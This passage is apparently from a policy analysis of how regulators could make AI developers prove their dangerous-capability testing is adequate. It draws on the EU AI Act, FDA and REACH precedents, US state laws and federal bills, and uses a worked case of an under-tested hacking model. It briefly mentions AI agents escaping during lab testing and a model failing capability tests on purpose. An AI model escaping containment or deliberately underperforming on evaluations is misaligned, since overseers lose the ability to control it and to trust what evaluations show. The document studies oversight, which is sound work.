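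The requests are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover elicitation. Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, where questions about elicitation would belong. The Act's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3% of turnover. The 7% mentioned in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, is the maximum for prohibited uses of AI.

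On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach, and it would not shift the burden of proof.

### The research exemption

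Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed official responds for the Commission that it will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

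The comparison is a reason to regulate escapes, but it does not show that this Act regulates them. The Commission has better arguments in the text. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, and signatories to the Code commit to managing risk during development, both before and after release. The exemption ends once a model is on the market, so it would not cover later tests of that model. It also excludes testing in real-world conditions, though that seems to mean planned trials rather than accidental escapes.

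Scannell's reading is still the more natural one for a model that no customer could yet use. Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower theory, that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would be easier to defend if the company later released the same model, because the Commission could then examine the risk assessment behind the release without claiming authority over research in general.

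The developer in the worked case might try the same defence, since it ran its 40 tasks before the release in March 2027. That defence should fail. Recital 114 of the Act calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release, and Article 55 would have very little effect if all pre-release testing were exempt. The Commission's complaint would be that the developer put the model on the market in March without an adequate evaluation, not that it conducted its research badly in February.

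If the developer had cancelled the release, the Commission would probably have no case. Whether the AI Office could have demanded access in February, while the developer was still deciding, is less clear. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the new powers include evaluations before release, but this is hard to reconcile with the exemption unless the developer cooperates. So in practice the Office will often first see a weak test when the model is already on sale.

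## Approval rules that make developers prove their testing adequate

Under an approval rule, a company may not sell a product until it has shown that the product meets a standard. A regulator would therefore see a weak test before the product's release. If the company's evidence has a gap, the product stays off the market, and nobody has to prove it dangerous. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission must prove the breach.

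American drug law and European chemicals law both start from this default, but they differ greatly in how closely regulators review the evidence before sale.

### New drugs in the United States

Section 355 of Title 21 of the US Code bars the sale of a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An applicant must submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Under FDA regulations, the agency can refuse an application if the company leaves out one of its own studies and doesn't explain why, so a company that submits only its best trial risks refusal.

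FDA doctors, statisticians and other scientists review the application. Section 355(d) lists the grounds for refusal, and four of them concern safety:

- The company did not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe.
- The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe.
- The manufacturing methods are inadequate.
- The FDA has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe.

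The FDA can refuse a drug without evidence that it has harmed or would harm anyone. To show that a drug is effective, the company needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. No drug is free of risk, so the FDA weighs the risks against the benefits for the use on the label.

The FDA usually rejects an application with a letter listing its deficiencies. The company can correct them, withdraw, or ask for a hearing, at which it bears the burden of proving that the drug is safe and effective. It can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, so it will seldom overturn the FDA's decision on a close scientific question.

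The thalidomide disaster shows how much it matters whether a drug can go on sale when the regulator does nothing. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the law let a new drug go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept telling the company that its safety data were incomplete. She did not have or need proof that the drug caused birth defects. That evidence arrived from Europe in late 1961, while the application was still pending. Congress abolished automatic approval the next year, so a drug now stays off the market if the agency does nothing.

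### Chemicals in the European Union

Article 5 of REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must generally register it first. The registration file identifies the substance and its uses and gives the results of tests listed in the regulation's annexes. The list of required tests grows at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. A company can omit a test if it justifies doing so on grounds the annexes accept, such as good data on a very similar substance.

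The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has three weeks to check that the file is complete. REACH expressly excludes data quality from this check. If ECHA does not object in that time, the company can start selling.

ECHA checks the quality of files later, and only for a share of them. The minimum was 5% until the EU raised it to 20% in 2020. If a file falls short, ECHA can order the missing tests. The company can appeal to a board within the agency, and then to the EU's General Court. The appeal to the board suspends the order. German federal agencies reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they had checked for high-volume chemicals did not comply with the rules. Article 5 therefore blocks the sale of chemicals with incomplete files, but companies can often sell those with poor ones.

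REACH is stricter about the most hazardous substances, which companies need specific permission to use. An applicant relying on the benefits of such a substance has to prove that no suitable alternative exists. In 2019 the General Court annulled the Commission's permission for certain lead pigments, holding that the Commission must refuse permission if uncertainty about alternatives remains. The applicant therefore bears a true burden of persuasion, although it concerns alternatives to the substance rather than tests of its safety.

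A registration rule like REACH's would do little to prevent under-elicitation unless its annexes specified the tools and the number of attempts. Without those details, the developer in the worked case could file its score of 4 out of 40, pass the completeness check and release the model three weeks later.

### State laws on frontier AI

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, covers California, New York and Illinois laws on the most powerful AI models. The laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and developers do not need a state's approval to release a model.

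California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but must prove the violation in court.

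SB 53 sets no minimum for elicitation. If a developer promised in its framework to make ten attempts per task and made only one, the attorney general would have a straightforward case. But a single attempt would break no promise if the developer hadn't committed to a number, so a cautious developer has a reason to promise little.

The attorney general might still use SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing 4 out of 40 as reassurance, without the settings, is arguably misleading. But the Act protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 does shift the burden of proof in one type of case, where a whistleblower shows that her report contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

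New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two months before the release in the worked case. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. As in California, the attorney general has to prove a violation. Penalties are up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

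California's governor had already vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but even it would not have required a licence. The state would have had to prove that a model was unreasonably dangerous.

### The federal proposals

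Three federal proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but they differ on who would have to prove what.

| Proposal | What happens before release | Who loses if the testing record has a gap |
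|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers, but no approval is necessary | Probably the government, which must justify any order against the model |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval, and private verifiers assess it | Probably the developer |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators test the model, which must meet federal standards | The developer if it has to show that it meets a standard, and the government if it has to show danger |

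The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then seek a hearing, at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order". A weak test alone would not justify an order. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

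Private verifiers would have a heavier burden than developers. The bill text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an organisation seeking a licence as a verifier to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. It would lose the licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless it could show that it had found the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and been ignored. A verifier that accepted 4 out of 40 at face value could therefore lose its business, so it would have a strong reason to demand better elicitation. The developer would still not have to prove its testing adequate. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

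Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to drug law. A developer would need approval before release, so a gap in its evidence should ordinarily count against the developer. The weight of the burden would depend on the standard for approval and on what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. If an approval rule treated the regulator's silence as consent, it would repeat the weakness that Congress removed from drug law in 1962.

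The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. One of its three sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that developers should "be able to show they've done their homework". This describes an approval rule, but the draft is only partly one. A model would have to meet federal standards, but the Secretary could block its release only if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. And because the government would run the tests, a developer could hardly be faulted for relying on a weak one, such as a test in which the evaluators made only one attempt per task.

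Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE draft's biggest problem is its timetable, because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would not have applied until July 2028, more than a year after the release in the worked case.

The White House has acted without waiting for Congress. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In December, a White House body called the SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

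### The worked case under an approval rule

If a rule modelled on drug law were already in force when the developer wanted to release its model, the regulator might require the following filing.

| What the developer files on hacking | What the regulator could refuse |
|---|---|
| The attackers it considered, and the score at which it would add safeguards | A threshold that the developer chose after seeing the score |
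| Every hacking test of the model, with its settings | A filing that leaves out a test without explanation |
| Scores for increasing numbers of attempts and tokens | A test that stopped while the score was still rising |
| Results with common tools, without refusals and after fine-tuning | Results from the public version alone |
| The reason for each failed run | A low score caused mainly by missing tools or time limits |
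| Attempts by skilled testers to get around the safeguards | Safeguards that nobody had seriously attacked |

The regulator could reject the developer's actual test on most of these grounds without the university's result of 24 out of 40 or any other evidence that the model could hack. In drug law terms, the developer did not use "all methods reasonably applicable", because tools and extra attempts were cheap and widely known.

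The developer could then run a better test, score 24 and apply again. A high score would not necessarily lead to refusal, because the developer could argue that strong safeguards and defensive uses make the model acceptable. The argument would then be about the safeguards, which also need proper testing.

To prevent disputes over whether testing is being judged in hindsight, the regulator could agree on the test plan with the developer in advance. The FDA does this for some drug trials, and can depart from the agreement only if the company consents or an important scientific question emerges after the trial begins. A powerful new elicitation method could raise such a question.

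Approval would have improved the patient's chances, but perhaps not by enough. In the earlier calculation, the chance that managers would act on a bad result was only 0.7. A regulator with the power to refuse might raise it to 0.95, which changes the probability of the whole chain to

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.456.

The chance of preventing the attack rises from about 34% to 46%. It would be hard to raise it further by regulating one developer, because an attacker may be able to use a different model, including one that somebody outside the country has published for download.

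### Can anyone prove that a capability is absent?

One successful attack shows that a model can hack, but a model that fails every attempt in testing may still be able to. If an approval rule required proof that a model can't hack, no developer could comply, and the regulator would have to ban every model or ignore the rule.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare side effects, so they ask companies to show that the risk is below a limit rather than zero. An international guideline that the FDA uses recommends testing a long-term drug for a non-life-threatening condition on about 1,500 people, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular serious side effect, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 3%. From 2008 to 2020, the FDA also asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an increase of more than 80% in heart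 attacks, strokes and similar events before approval, and often an increase of more than 30% afterwards.

The same statistics work for repeated attempts at a hacking task. If a model fails *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

After one failure, *p* is 95%, so the developer's single attempts establish almost nothing about the 36 tasks that the model failed. After 300 failures, *p* is about 1%, but an attacker can also try 300 times. If the regulator wants to be confident that an attacker with ten tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the developer must show about 585 failures in a row. At AISI's average of $10 per run, this costs about $5,850 per task, or $234,000 for all forty, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

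The calculation covers only the methods the developer used. It may not hold if an attacker finds a better scaffold or trains the model further, or if the model is failing on purpose. A regulator can partly allow for better methods with a safety margin. Toxicologists have traditionally taken the highest dose that does no harm to animals and divided it by 100, to allow for differences between species and between people. For hacking, the regulator could start from the improvement of more than 40% that Wei and colleagues achieved. If it considered a score of 20 out of 40 dangerous, it could set the limit for the developer's own best score at 14, since a 40% improvement would raise that to just under 20.

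But a margin cannot make up for a weak test. Even if the regulator allowed for a fivefold improvement and set the limit at 4, the developer in the worked case would pass with its single attempts, although the model could solve 24 tasks. The rule therefore has to specify the testing effort as well as the margin. Any margin for elicitation would also be largely a guess, without the decades of data that toxicologists have for theirs, and might need frequent revision.

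This answers the objection for known elicitation methods, which are the subject of most elicitation disputes, but not for methods that nobody has invented yet. An approval would have to mean that the model had passed a demanding test on a particular date, and the regulator would need the power to reopen the approval.

### Delay

The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a wholly new drug about a year after receiving it, and on a priority application in about eight months. Competitors could overtake an AI model in that time. Delay also has a safety drawback, because defenders must wait for a model that could find weaknesses in a hospital's network.

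Research on drugs suggests that slow approval can do a lot of harm. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers therefore seems to be a better way to save time than tightening deadlines.

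An AI review could be much shorter than a drug review, because the test subjects are copies of a program and can run in parallel. A review of a few weeks, in line with the Code of Practice's 20 business days, seems realistic if the developer has tested properly. In the worked case, a longer review would be mostly the developer's fault.

### Expertise and the advantage to large companies

A regulator that can't judge elicitation will either approve weak tests or refuse good ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass an assessment before release constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, has the staff and tools to keep up. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent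 than building a private industry of assessors.

Given the number of companies, the task is probably manageable, but Congress would still have to fund it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill uses a single line of its definitions to create the official responsible for most of its rules. Private verifiers could do some of the office's work, but a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier may prefer a lenient one.

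Approval rules can also protect established companies from competition. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that stricter drug regulation had badly damaged research productivity at small American firms, while the largest firms gained from weaker competition. The FDA now charges more than $4 million for a full drug application, although it waives the fee for a small company's first application.

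The concern is weaker for the federal AI bills. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. Companies that large can afford $234,000 for a hacking test. But a company's size is a poor guide to whether its model can hack, so a smaller company could release an equally capable model without an assessment. A threshold based on a cheap preliminary test would be better targeted, but developers could fail to draw out a model's full abilities in that test too.

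### Sharkey's case for combining approval with liability

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that the United States should regulate AI as it does drugs and medical devices, with strict review before release and product liability afterwards. Clinical trials can't reveal everything about a drug, because a far larger and more varied group of people takes it once it is on sale. Lawsuits give the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for problems, and the regulator can use the findings to tighten its requirements. She thinks liability can serve as a transitional measure until regulators know enough about AI to set good standards.

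Her argument fits elicitation well because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. The test that justified approval in March may be out of date by September. Liability gives a developer a reason to repeat the test, which an approval rule alone may not do. Approval would also help claimants. The developer would have had to file its settings before release, and if the regulator published its review, as the FDA does for approved drugs, the hospital could describe the test in its complaint without waiting for discovery.

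The combination works only if approval does not protect the developer from lawsuits. American law is divided on this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device barred most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a musician who had lost her arm after an injection to sue over the drug's FDA-approved warning label. Congress would need to choose between these approaches in any AI bill, and Sharkey's argument supports the second. The SAFE draft would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

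Liability also covers harm too small for the approval rules. The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws also require a single incident. A regulator could refuse to approve a model because it might cause an attack on that scale, but an attack that injures one patient would fall far below the threshold, and the patient would still have to sue.
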